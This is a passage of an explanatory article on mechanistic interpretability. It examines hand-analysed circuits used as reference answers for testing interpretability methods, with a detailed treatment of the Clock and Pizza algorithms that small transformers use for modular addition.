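# Hand-Analysed Neural Network Mechanisms as Reference Answers for Interpretability Methods

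## What is a hand-worked reference answer in interpretability?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training data, but an automatic process sets the weights, and nobody writes down the procedure those weights carry out. Researchers have built many methods for recovering this procedure, but the methods are hard to test. Researchers can only check whether a method found the right mechanism if they already know what the mechanism is, and for ordinary trained networks they don't know this in advance.

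A hand-worked *reference answer* is a published account of how a network does a task, worked out by hand and used to test new interpretability methods. Over the past few years, research groups have produced such accounts for a few small networks and narrow tasks, such as how a tiny transformer adds two numbers modulo a prime, or how the language model GPT-2 small picks which of two people in a sentence receives a drink. Researchers can run a new method on the same network and task and measure how much of the published account it recovers. These accounts are research findings about mechanisms that nobody designed, so they may be wrong. If one is wrong, a method that repeats its mistake will score better than a method that corrects it.

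Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tracr* that researchers often cannot tell whether an interpretation succeeded, because they do not know what program the network learned. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) describe relying on circuits that people found by hand as "expensive and possibly unreliable" in *InterpBench*.

### What a transformer computes

The accounts all concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For example, GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with "18", "19" or some larger two-digit number. It receives the first year as two tokens, "15" and "17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien analysed this behaviour in 2023 under the name Greater-Than.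 *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes their analysis as an example of how such work usually goes.

At each token position the model keeps a list of numbers, the *residual stream* (768 numbers per position in GPT-2 small). It begins as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer adds to it in two steps. If h is the stream on entry, the attention heads turn it into h′ = h + Attn(h), and the MLP layer turns that into h′ + MLP(h′). Because layers only add to the stream, its final value is the starting encoding plus the sum of every component's output, so each component's contribution can be examined separately. In the example, a late layer can still read what an early layer wrote at "17". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the derivation in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They leave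 out layer normalisation, a rescaling step, arguing that a linear map and a scale factor approximate it well for a fixed input.

An *attention head* moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position so far, then turns the match between the query and each key into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average what it reads at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. For example, one head might bring the information that the war began in a year ending in 17 to the final "15", where the model makes its prediction.

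An *MLP layer* works on each position separately. It expands the stream at that position into a longer list of numbers (the neurons), passes each through a nonlinear function, and maps the result back. Hanna, Liu and Variengien attributed the comparison of years to MLP layers late in the network.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. In the example, "18" should get a higher logit than "16". The *logit difference* is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a specified wrong answer, and it is a common measure of how well a model does a task.

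### Circuits and how researchers test them

Researchers draw all this as a graph. The *nodes* are components, such as heads and MLP layers, and an *edge* runs from one component to any later one that reads its output. Because everything passes through the shared stream, a head in the first layer has an edge to every component in later layers. This gives GPT-2 small about 32,000 edges in the graph that Conmy and colleagues use. A *circuit* is a subgraph that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. The circuit for Greater-Than, for example, consists of a few heads that fetch the year, the MLP layers that do the comparison, and the edges between them.

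*Ablation* tests such a claim by replacing a component's output, usually in one of three ways. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, so the head that carries the year adds nothing. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many prompts, so it still adds something typical of a year but nothing specific to 1517. Resampling ablation uses the head's output from another prompt, such as one in which the war began in 1501, so later layers receive normal input with the wrong year.

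The choice of ablation method matters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification (IOI), the task in the sentence about the drink. They found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average value that zeroing removes. They used means instead, but a mean removes only what varies among the averaged prompts. One name occurs twice in all their test sentences, and averaging over those sentences would have preserved that clue, so they averaged over sentences with three different names. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling, citing an argument by Chan and colleagues (2022) that zeros and means both push the network into states far from any that a real input would produce.

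*Activation patching* is the same copying of activations between runs, and researchers often use it to put information back. One runs the model on two prompts, copies a component's activation from one run into the other, and looks at how far the output follows. If the head that carries the year matters, then copying its output from the 1517 prompt into the 1501 prompt should make the model avoid low numbers. In their graduate textbook, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, express the effect as a fraction:

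effect = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

Here P is the probability of the target answer. The clean prompt elicits that answer, and the corrupted prompt does not. Suppose the target has probability 0.9 on the clean prompt, 0.1 on the corrupted prompt and 0.5 after patching. The component then accounts for half the gap. Path patching applies the same idea to a single edge.

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare the circuit's output with the full model's. How closely they match is the circuit's *faithfulness*. If the full model puts 90 per cent of its probability on years above 17 and the circuit alone puts 85 per cent there, the circuit is fairly faithful on that measure. Some papers compare task scores like this one, and others compare the entire output distributions.

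A high score does not show that the model ordinarily works this way. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, stress that the surviving components receive altered inputs, so they may compute something they do not compute in the intact model. Circuits also usually reproduce only part of the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues say they typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour, but cite no measurement for the figure.

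### Three ways to know a mechanism

A network's mechanism can count as known for different reasons. Researchers may have analysed an ordinarily trained network and published what they found. They may have written a program and translated it directly into weights, for example with Tracr, the compiler by Lindner and colleagues. Or they may have trained a network under a penalty that pushes its internals to follow an algorithm chosen in advance, as Gupta and colleagues did for the models in InterpBench.

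Only the analysis of an ordinary network is a discovery, so only it can be wrong in the way a discovery can. With compiled weights, the program comes before the network, and a mismatch between them is a bug in the compiler. When a network is trained to follow an algorithm, the training may not have worked. Gupta and colleagues check this by swapping in activations from other inputs, both inside and outside the intended circuit, but they know which algorithm they are checking for. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, which was trained on ordinary text, so they had to infer its circuit from experiments. They chose the experiments and the level of detail, and stopped when the explanation seemed good enough to publish, so someone else could run another experiment and get a result that doesn't fit it.

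Hand-worked cases remain attractive because their networks learned their tasks through normal training. The mechanism in a built network is known with certainty, but the network is somewhat less realistic. For example, most of the weights in a Tracr model are zero.

### Location, role and algorithm

A reference answer, such as the one for Greater-Than, usually makes several kinds of claim. A claim about *location* is about which components, and which edges between them, matter for the task. For Greater-Than, this includes a list of heads and MLP layers. A claim about *role* describes what each component does, such as "this head fetches the year". The most ambitious claim is about the *algorithm*, the procedure that the components carry out together, such as "the model fetches the year and then raises the score of every larger number".

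Researchers can settle these to different degrees. Ablation and patching test location directly, though the results are relative to the chosen replacement. Automated circuit discovery, which uses an algorithm to search for a circuit, mostly addresses only location. Conmy and colleagues automate the search for the subgraph and leave people to explain its parts. A method can therefore match a reference answer perfectly on location without showing what the components do. Even the answer on location depends on whether researchers count heads or edges. The IOI circuit consists of 26 attention heads in the original paper and 963 edges in the version that Geng and colleagues use.

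A component's role is harder to determine, partly because the component can behave differently when the experimenter ablates its neighbours. Wang and colleagues found heads that copy the correct name to the output only after the heads that normally do so are ablated. They also found induction heads, whose function earlier work had described, serving an unexpected purpose in the IOI sentence.

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-2 small finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. This procedure solves the task, but showing that the network uses it requires evidence about the roles of individual heads, not just matching outputs.

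The reference answer for modular addition is an algorithm that turns addition into rotation around a circle. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) claim to "fully reverse engineer" this algorithm and give four lines of evidence, ranging from periodic patterns in the weights to ablations of particular frequencies. The network they analysed has a single layer, so a list of the components that matter would contain almost no information. If the algorithm is wrong, so is most of the reference answer, whereas the list of heads in the IOI circuit could be right even if the three-step procedure were wrong.

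*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, describes reverse engineering as a cycle of decomposition, description and validation. In this cycle, decomposition produces a list of components and description produces an account of their roles, and each needs to be validated separately.

### The cases in use, and how people teach them

The table lists the hand-worked cases that researchers use as reference answers. In the induction case, a model continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Elhage and colleagues described the mechanism in 2021 in a small transformer without MLP layers, and Olsson and colleagues studied it in larger models in 2022. The docstring case, from Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), concerns the documentation of Python functions. The acronym circuit, from García-Carrasco and colleagues (2024), has eight attention heads and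 is the smallest of the listed circuits found in GPT-2 small.

| Case | Task | Model | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Given a and b, output a + b modulo 113 (100 and 50 give 37) | One-layer transformer | Nanda and colleagues |
| Induction | Continue "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley" | Two-layer transformer with attention only | Elhage and colleagues; Olsson and colleagues |
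| IOI | Continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" | GPT-2 small | Wang and colleagues |
| Greater-Than | Continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17 | GPT-2 small | Hanna, Liu and Variengien |
| Docstring | Supply the name of the next argument in a Python function's documentation | A language transformer smaller than GPT-2 small | Heimersheim and Janiak |
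| Acronym | Predict the letters of an acronym | GPT-2 small | García-Carrasco and colleagues |

Surveys and textbooks from 2026 teach the main cases as established results. Barez and colleagues name induction heads, IOI and modular arithmetic as the work that took the field from image models to language models. They use induction heads as a worked example in three parts of their survey, though they add that the mechanism gets more complex in larger models. van Duijn and colleagues tell students that the discovery of induction heads was a landmark and that the IOI study "remains the standard for manual tracing". *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, describes induction heads as a primary mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) says Nanda and colleagues "fully reverse-engineered"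 modular addition, and in the next sentence mentions that other researchers found a second algorithm for the same task.

Some research papers rely on these cases more heavily than the textbooks do. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) study what happens inside a model when engineers delete some of its weights to make it cheaper to run. They take the "fully characterised" IOI circuit as ground truth. Wang and colleagues were more modest about their circuit, reporting that it failed the hardest of their own tests and leaving the MLP layers for future work. That omission is awkward here because the pruning study's most striking result comes from removing MLP neurons, which the reference answer does not explain. When 30 per cent of these neurons are removed by a magnitude criterion, all 26 heads in the circuit remain,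 but the share of sentences in which GPT-2 small picks the right name falls from 94.8 to 17.7 per cent.

Claims also become stronger as people retell them. In these two examples, this happens to the claims about role and algorithm, but not to those about location. Wang and colleagues speculate that the heads that push against the correct name might help the model hedge. Faumi and Sumanathilaka drop the "might" and call the same heads a "self-correcting brake". Van Duijn and colleagues give the correct number of heads but present the task as coreference resolution, in which a model links a later mention of a name to a person introduced earlier. The original paper describes a simpler procedure, in which the network only has to drop the repeated name and output the other one.

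Geng and colleagues are more cautious, taking the published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym as starting points and measuring them alongside alternative circuits of the same size, "rather than assuming that a reference must always perform better".

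## How does a small network add modulo a prime, according to the first full account?

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours: 50 + 80 is 130, which wraps around to 17. The blog post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) gave the first detailed account of how a small transformer does this kind of addition. Nanda and colleagues expanded it into the paper that researchers now use as the reference answer. They claim the network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and compares the result with every possible answer.

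### The network and its training

The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads followed by an MLP layer of 512 neurons. Each input is three tokens, a, b and "=", and the network gives its answer at the "=" position as 113 logits, one for each candidate answer c. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. They trained for 40,000 epochs, or full passes through the training set, and used *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error.

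The network soon answers all its training questions correctly but does badly on the test questions, which suggests it has memorised the training pairs. After around 10,000 epochs, its test accuracy climbs to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues first reported this late and abrupt generalisation in 2022, and researchers call it *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues worked out the mechanism to explain grokking, rather than to build a test case for other methods.

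### Addition as rotation

Let k be a whole number from 1 to 56, and let w_k = 2πk/113. The network represents a as a point on a circle at the angle w_k·a, with coordinates cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and does the same for b. Adding 113 to a moves the point through k full turns, so the representation already wraps around as modular addition requires. The embedding matrix carries out this step. It is a lookup table with one entry per number, so it can store 113 values of a sine wave as easily as any other 113 values.

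Next the network needs the point for a + b. It has coordinates rather than angles, so it has to use trigonometric identities. If α stands for the angle w_k·a and β for the angle w_k·b, the first coordinate of the new point is

cos(α + β) = cos α·cos β − sin α·sin β

and the second is

sin(α + β) = sin α·cos β + cos α·sin β

This is the difficult step, because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and a matrix can only form weighted sums. Nanda and colleagues attribute this multiplication to the attention heads and the MLP layer.

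Finally, the network compares a + b with each candidate c:

cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b))·cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b))·sin(w_k c)

For any given c, cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are constants, so the output weights can store them. A weighted sum then gives a result that is 1 when c is the right answer and smaller for every other c. The network does all this at a few values of k, its *key frequencies*, and the logit for c is a weighted sum of the resulting cosines. Nanda and colleagues call the whole procedure Fourier multiplication. In their main network the key frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

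With a single frequency, the right answer would score highest, but only narrowly, because some wrong answer scores 0.998 whatever k is. Adding several frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at another. The table shows this for 50 + 80, with rounded values and equal weights on the five cosines (the real network weights them unequally).

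| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 9 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

At k = 14, the answer 9 scores almost the same as 17, but at k = 35 it scores far lower. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, which tie at 2.59, about half the score of the right answer. Being numerically close to the right answer doesn't help, since 18 has the lowest score in the table.

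### Evidence from the main network

Nanda and colleagues begin by treating the embedding as a function of the input number and applying a Fourier transform, which can write any function on 113 points as a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies. Only six frequencies stand out, and later parts of the network use five of them. If the network had no special use for waves, the embedding's strength would be spread fairly evenly over all 56. The same frequencies appear throughout the network. One head's attention pattern repeats at frequency 35, and the logits contain just 20 strong components out of a possible 12,769, which are the four products of sines and cosines at each of the five frequencies.

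The paper calls this evidence "suggestive", which seems right. The evidence supports the claim that the embedding's role is to place numbers on circles. It does little to identify the algorithm, since other procedures that work with points on circles would need the same waves.

The output weights provide a stronger test of the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues combine the last two matrices into a single map from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. If the account is right, this map should contain only ten patterns, cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) at each of the five key frequencies. Keeping only those ten leaves a residual of under 0.55 per cent of the map's size. Each pattern also has its own weighted sum of neurons, which should match the algorithm. For example, the sum for cos(w_14 c) should be a multiple of cos(w_14(a+b)), so its two product terms should have equal and opposite coefficients. The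 measured coefficients are 44.6 and −43.6. Across all ten sums, the predicted term explains between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of the variance.

These near-equal coefficients are good evidence for the algorithm, because the identities require them, and a network could favour certain frequencies without having them. The logits also fit the algorithm, since five cosines, with one fitted weight each, explain 95 per cent of the variance in about 1.4 million logit values.

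The paper examines individual heads and neurons to find out how the products arise. A head multiplies its attention weight by the value it reads. In heads 0 and 2, both are waves at the same frequency (35 for head 0 and 52 for head 2), so the output contains the products that the identities need. Attention in heads 1 and 3 varies at frequency 42 but in opposite ways, so when one head attends mostly to a, the other attends mostly to b. Their combined output is a stronger copy of the two embeddings. The paper speculates that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these two heads make up for it. For each of the four heads, a single-frequency formula explains at least 97.9 per cent of the variance in the attention pattern.

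No head multiplies at frequencies 14, 41 or 42, so the MLP layer must create those products. Its neurons use ReLU, a function that passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU doesn't look like a multiplier, and Nanda and Lieberum call its use here very surprising. But they give an approximation that shows how it can work:

ReLU(0.5 + cos(w_k a) + cos(w_k b)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695·cos(w_k a) + 0.695·cos(w_k b) + 0.43·cos(w_k a)·cos(w_k b)

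The output has a product term that the input lacks. In the trained network, 433 of the 512 neurons have more than 85 per cent of their variance explained by a formula of this general kind, containing sines and cosines of a and b at one frequency and the products between them. The frequencies also stay separate. For example, the 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 affect the logits only through waves of that frequency. These results are evidence about role, down to single neurons, but weaker evidence about the algorithm, because the formula has nine free coefficients per neuron and describes what a neuron contains without deriving it from the weights.

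The remaining evidence comes from ablations, and the table gives the test loss after each one. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. A network that spread its probability evenly over the 113 answers would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
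| Keep only the cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) terms in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten predicted directions in the MLP output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing any one key frequency from the logits raises the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency does not. These results support claims about location, meaning frequencies and directions rather than heads. The paper also reports a few ablations of whole components. Zeroing the attention heads raises the loss to 24.3. Removing the skip connection around the MLP layer leaves accuracy unchanged, so the paper's analysis omits it.

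Replacing the network's logits with the formula cuts the loss by about four fifths, which suggests that whatever the formula leaves out is noise and not a missing part of the mechanism. The lower loss also means that the formula is not an exact copy of the network. At losses this low, the network gets every question right, and the changes only affect how close the probability of the correct answer is to 1. Tests on the logits also can't show how the earlier layers produced the cosines. Keeping only the neurons' terms in a + b is a more relevant test of that, and it also lowers the loss.

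### Other seeds and other networks

The key frequencies differ from one training run to the next. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the main one only in their random starting point, and found three or four key frequencies in each. One run used 40, 44 and 53, none of which appear in the main network. A method that reported the main network's frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) for a new run would therefore be wrong. The procedure does carry over between runs. The predicted terms again explained between 92.7 and 99.3 per cent of the variance in the read-off directions. Removing the key frequencies made all four networks worse than guessing, and removing everything else improved them.

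They also varied the amount of training data, the modulus, the number of layers and the form of regularisation (the pressure towards simpler solutions that weight decay usually provides). They conclude that every network that trained with weight decay and generalised uses "some variation" of the algorithm, but the fit varies between networks. With a modulus of 109, the cosines explain 95 to 98 per cent of the variance in the logits, but in two-layer transformers they explain 84 to 92 per cent. In one network trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, with only two key frequencies, they explain 64 per cent. Three networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reach 71 to 74 per cent at the lowest dropout rate, and their embeddings are not sparse in frequency. The researchers suspect that these networks needed longer training and more redundancy.

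Networks trained on 60 per cent or more of the pairs still learn the algorithm, but they generalise straight away instead of grokking. Learning the algorithm therefore does not require delayed generalisation.

Other researchers have checked parts of the account. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared three networks that had learned addition modulo 97. The five strongest frequencies held 98.5 per cent of the embedding's energy in the transformer, but about 75 per cent in the two networks built only from MLP layers. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks modulo 31 under different learning rules and found that they also relied on a small set of frequencies, though one rule spread this reliance over more of them. Both results confirm the sparse frequencies but, as in the original network, a sparse spectrum doesn't establish how a network combines a with b.

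Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, place the algorithm in a more general theory. Addition modulo 113 is one example of combining two elements of a mathematical group, and shuffling five objects twice in a row is another. They propose that a network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and scores each candidate answer by the trace of a matrix product (the sum of its diagonal entries). For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2·cos(w_k(a+b−c)), the same formula up to a factor of two. This makes the trigonometry look less like a peculiarity of one network. However, two of the three authors had worked on the original paper, and the two papers use largely the same kinds of evidence, so the second extends the account more than it independently checks it.

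### Restricted and excluded loss

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they defined two measures to find when in training it began to use them. *Restricted loss* is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the terms in a + b at the key frequencies. It is low if the Fourier mechanism can solve the task alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training questions after removing only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can still answer from memory.

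For the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is memorising. From then until about epoch 9,400, training and test losses barely move, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, so the network is gradually coming to depend on the key frequencies. Test loss then drops sharply between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removes what is left of the memorised answers. The network has therefore built most of the mechanism before its accuracy jumps, which doesn't fit the idea that it finds the solution by chance.

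This gave researchers with no interest in modular addition a reason to care about the account. Chughtai and colleagues applied the same two measures to a network that composes shuffles of five objects, and found the same three phases, partly overlapping. They also report final values of the measures for seven groups. Excluding the predicted terms ruins performance in every case, but restricting the network to them doesn't always preserve it. For transformers on addition modulo 113, the restriction raises the average loss over four seeds from 2.67 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.02. That loss is still low, and one poor run could account for the average, but the same restriction improved the original network's performance.

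Barez and colleagues note a practical limit of the measures, which is that researchers derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues also say they cannot predict when the jump will happen. Nanda and Lieberum note a smaller flaw in excluded loss. They fitted its coefficients on all the data, so this measure of performance on the training questions depends partly on the test questions. Barez and colleagues add that no study has shown that quantitative findings about grokking carry over to the large-scale training of language models.

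### What the account leaves unexplained

The blog post covers unresolved questions more openly than the paper does. In a later review of the work, Nanda writes that "even this model has some details we didn't fully understand".

The embedding contains a sixth frequency, k = 31, which the neurons never use. There is also a group of neurons that belongs to no particular frequency and fires on every input. ReLU has no effect on neurons that always fire, and Nanda and Lieberum aren't sure what purpose this group serves. They also found a small, sudden change at epoch 43,000 in a longer training run, when the network began to attend to the "=" token. They analysed the network as it was before this change and didn't investigate the change further.

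The account also doesn't explain why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes the same point about the earlier literature in general, which shows that waves can do modular addition but not that training has to produce them. The choice and number of frequencies also seem arbitrary.

The most important gap is in the multiplication step. Nanda and Lieberum call its details "highly convoluted" and put them in the appendices of their notebook. There is good evidence that the neurons contain the right products, and the attention heads account for some of them. The rest depend on hundreds of ReLU neurons, which the paper describes mainly by fitting formulas to their outputs. The rival Pizza algorithm also differs at this step, where the network combines a with b. It averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

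## Is the published account of modular addition right?

Researchers have since challenged the multiplication step in the account by Nanda and colleagues. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that a small change to the attention heads makes a network reach similar scores using a different algorithm. Later papers disagree about whether there are two algorithms, and one claims that the original algorithm doesn't arise in practice.

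### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One learned its attention weights. The other had uniform attention, meaning that its heads gave every position the same fixed weight and so could only add up their inputs. Both solved the task and represented the numbers as points on circles. The researchers gave the name *Clock* to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, and looked for a second algorithm that the uniform-attention network could use without multiplying.

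Their answer, *Pizza*, starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. Take one key frequency k, let w = 2πk/59, and write α for the angle w·a and β for the angle w·b. The midpoint has coordinates

(cos α + cos β)/2 = cos((α−β)/2)·cos((α+β)/2)

(sin α + sin β)/2 = cos((α−β)/2)·sin((α+β)/2)

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre at half the angle the network needs. If cos((α−β)/2) is negative, it also lies on the wrong side of the centre. Absolute values fix both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Setting t = (α+β)/2 gives

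|cos α + cos β|/2 − |sin α + sin β|/2 ≈ |cos((α−β)/2)|·cos(α+β)

The same calculation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives a matching expression with sin(α+β). ReLU neurons can do this easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The output weights then compare the result with each candidate c, as in Clock, and the two algorithms end with these logits at each frequency:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)|·cos(w(a+b−c))

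All the midpoints for a given answer lie on one line through the circle's centre, so the answers divide the disc into slices, which is where the name comes from.

The extra factor in Pizza doesn't change which answer scores highest, but it can make its lead over the other answers very small. With k = 1, the factor is 1 when a and b are equal and about 0.03 when they are 29 apart, almost opposite each other on the circle. Their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. Using several frequencies helps, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

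Zhong and colleagues tested this by deleting all but one circle from the embedding of the uniform network. The Pizza formula then explained at least 99.18 per cent of the variance in the logits, against about 75 per cent for Clock. The network got 32.8 per cent of questions right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. With one circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The network with learned attention got 100 per cent right with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b.

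### Measures for telling them apart

To classify many networks automatically, the researchers defined two measures. The first, *gradient symmetricity*, is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. Pizza uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the gradients are identical and the measure is 1. For an ideal Clock with one frequency, the similarity is cos(w(a−b)), which averages to zero over all pairs.

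The uniform network scored 0.99 and the network with learned attention scored 0.33. The 0.99 is weak evidence for Pizza, because a network with uniform attention receives little besides the sum of the two embeddings, whatever it does with that sum. The 0.33 shows that the network with learned attention isn't simply averaging, but the score is also some way from an ideal Clock's.

*Distance irrelevance* uses only the logit of the correct answer. It is the standard deviation of this logit among pairs with the same a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. If the logit depends only on a − b, as it should in a Pizza network, the measure is 0. If a − b has no effect, it is close to 1. The uniform network scored 0.17 and the other 0.85. Zhong and colleagues treat this measure as the decisive test for Pizza. They say that Pizza networks typically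 score below 0.4, though they use a cut-off of 0.6 to map where each algorithm occurs.

For that map, they trained networks with attention partway between the two designs. Each network uses r·M + (1−r)·J, where M is the matrix of learned attention weights, J is a matrix of ones and r is the *attention rate*. The measures indicated Pizza at low rates and Clock at high rates, with a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed a higher rate to become Clocks. The researchers suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because an attention weight is still a single number. They also expect hybrids that use Clock at some frequencies and Pizza at others.

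The map leaves out most of the networks. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy had circular embeddings by the researchers' criterion, as did 6 to 12 per cent of transformers with two to four layers. The criterion is strict because each of the embedding's four strongest components must be almost a pure wave, so a network that mixes two frequencies in one component would fail. Still, Zhong and colleagues left the networks that failed for future study.

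### Inside the MLP layer

The Pizza algorithm requires the MLP layer to double an angle, from (α+β)/2 to α+β. Zhong and colleagues checked that the layer does this by running the network on every input. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues object that this treats the layer as a black box. They make the same objection to the original paper, which one of them (Chan) co-wrote. They try to explain the doubling from the weights, in networks with uniform attention trained on addition modulo 59.

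They found that each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has a phase φ. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, its input is cos((α+β)/2 + φ). Its output weight for candidate c is proportional to cos(γ + 2φ), where γ = w·c, so the phase on the way out is twice the phase on the way in. The phases are also spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral over all phases:

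∫ ReLU(cos((α+β)/2 + φ))·cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(α+β−γ), with φ running from −π to π

The right-hand side is the cosine needed to compute the logits. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in the schoolbook method for finding the area under a curve. Its phase determines the rectangle's height, and the size of its weights determines the width. In the main network studied, the sum over neurons differs from the true integral by 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the frequency.

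This account explains how a layer of ReLU neurons can produce a clean cosine, which the fitted formulas of Nanda and colleagues did not explain. Yip and colleagues also used it to bound the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair of inputs. Their bounds were between 48 and 70 per cent, and any bound below 100 per cent means that the explanation carries some information about the layer. The bounds are much larger than the measured errors because the researchers had no efficient way to account for gaps and overlaps between the rectangles.

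The pattern is common but not universal. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points. They ran the remaining checks on the 100 in which every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. The errors were below 10 per cent for 295 of the 358 combinations of network and frequency, but the phases passed the test for even spacing in only 54 of the 100 networks.

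One result complicates the distinction between Clock and Pizza. These networks cannot multiply in their attention heads, yet the Clock formula fits the main network's logits better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. When Yip and colleagues split each ReLU into x/2 and |x|/2, the logits from the |x|/2 part fit Pizza better, as expected, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85 for Clock.

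They trace the difference to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, at twice the main one. It adds a multiple of −cos(α−β)·cos(α+β−γ) to the logits, which favours the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite, which is also when the Pizza factor is small. For example, the Pizza factor ranges from 0 to 1, but subtracting 0.42·cos(α−β) from it gives a value between 0.42 and 0.72. The combined logit therefore depends much less on a − b and looks more like Clock's. Zhong and colleagues had already found circles at doubled frequencies with the same formula. They called these circles "accompanying pizzas" and judged that they contributed little to the final predictions.

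Logits are therefore poor evidence for either algorithm. The main network of Yip and colleagues only adds its embeddings, yet the Clock formula fits it slightly better than it fits the original network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* also finds that each formula explains 81 per cent of the variance in artificial logits built from the other. The paper therefore checks whether adding Pizza terms to the Clock terms improves the fit in its networks trained modulo 31. The Pizza terms add at most 0.0012 to the explained variance, compared with 0.19 on artificial Pizza logits, and distance irrelevance is between 0.976 and 0.990. These logits are clearly Clock-like, but distance irrelevance is also computed from logits, so a Pizza network with a strong second frequency could score high on it too.

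### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. They find that the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, both at the same frequency, closely fits the *preactivation* of each first-layer neuron, which is the number that enters its ReLU. This sum has degree 1, meaning that it contains no products of the two waves. They call neurons that fit this formula *simple neurons*.

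Nanda and colleagues described neurons with formulas of degree 2, which contain products. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the ReLU's output, and a ReLU can turn a sum of waves into a product. The disagreement is over whether the attention heads form some products before the MLP layer.

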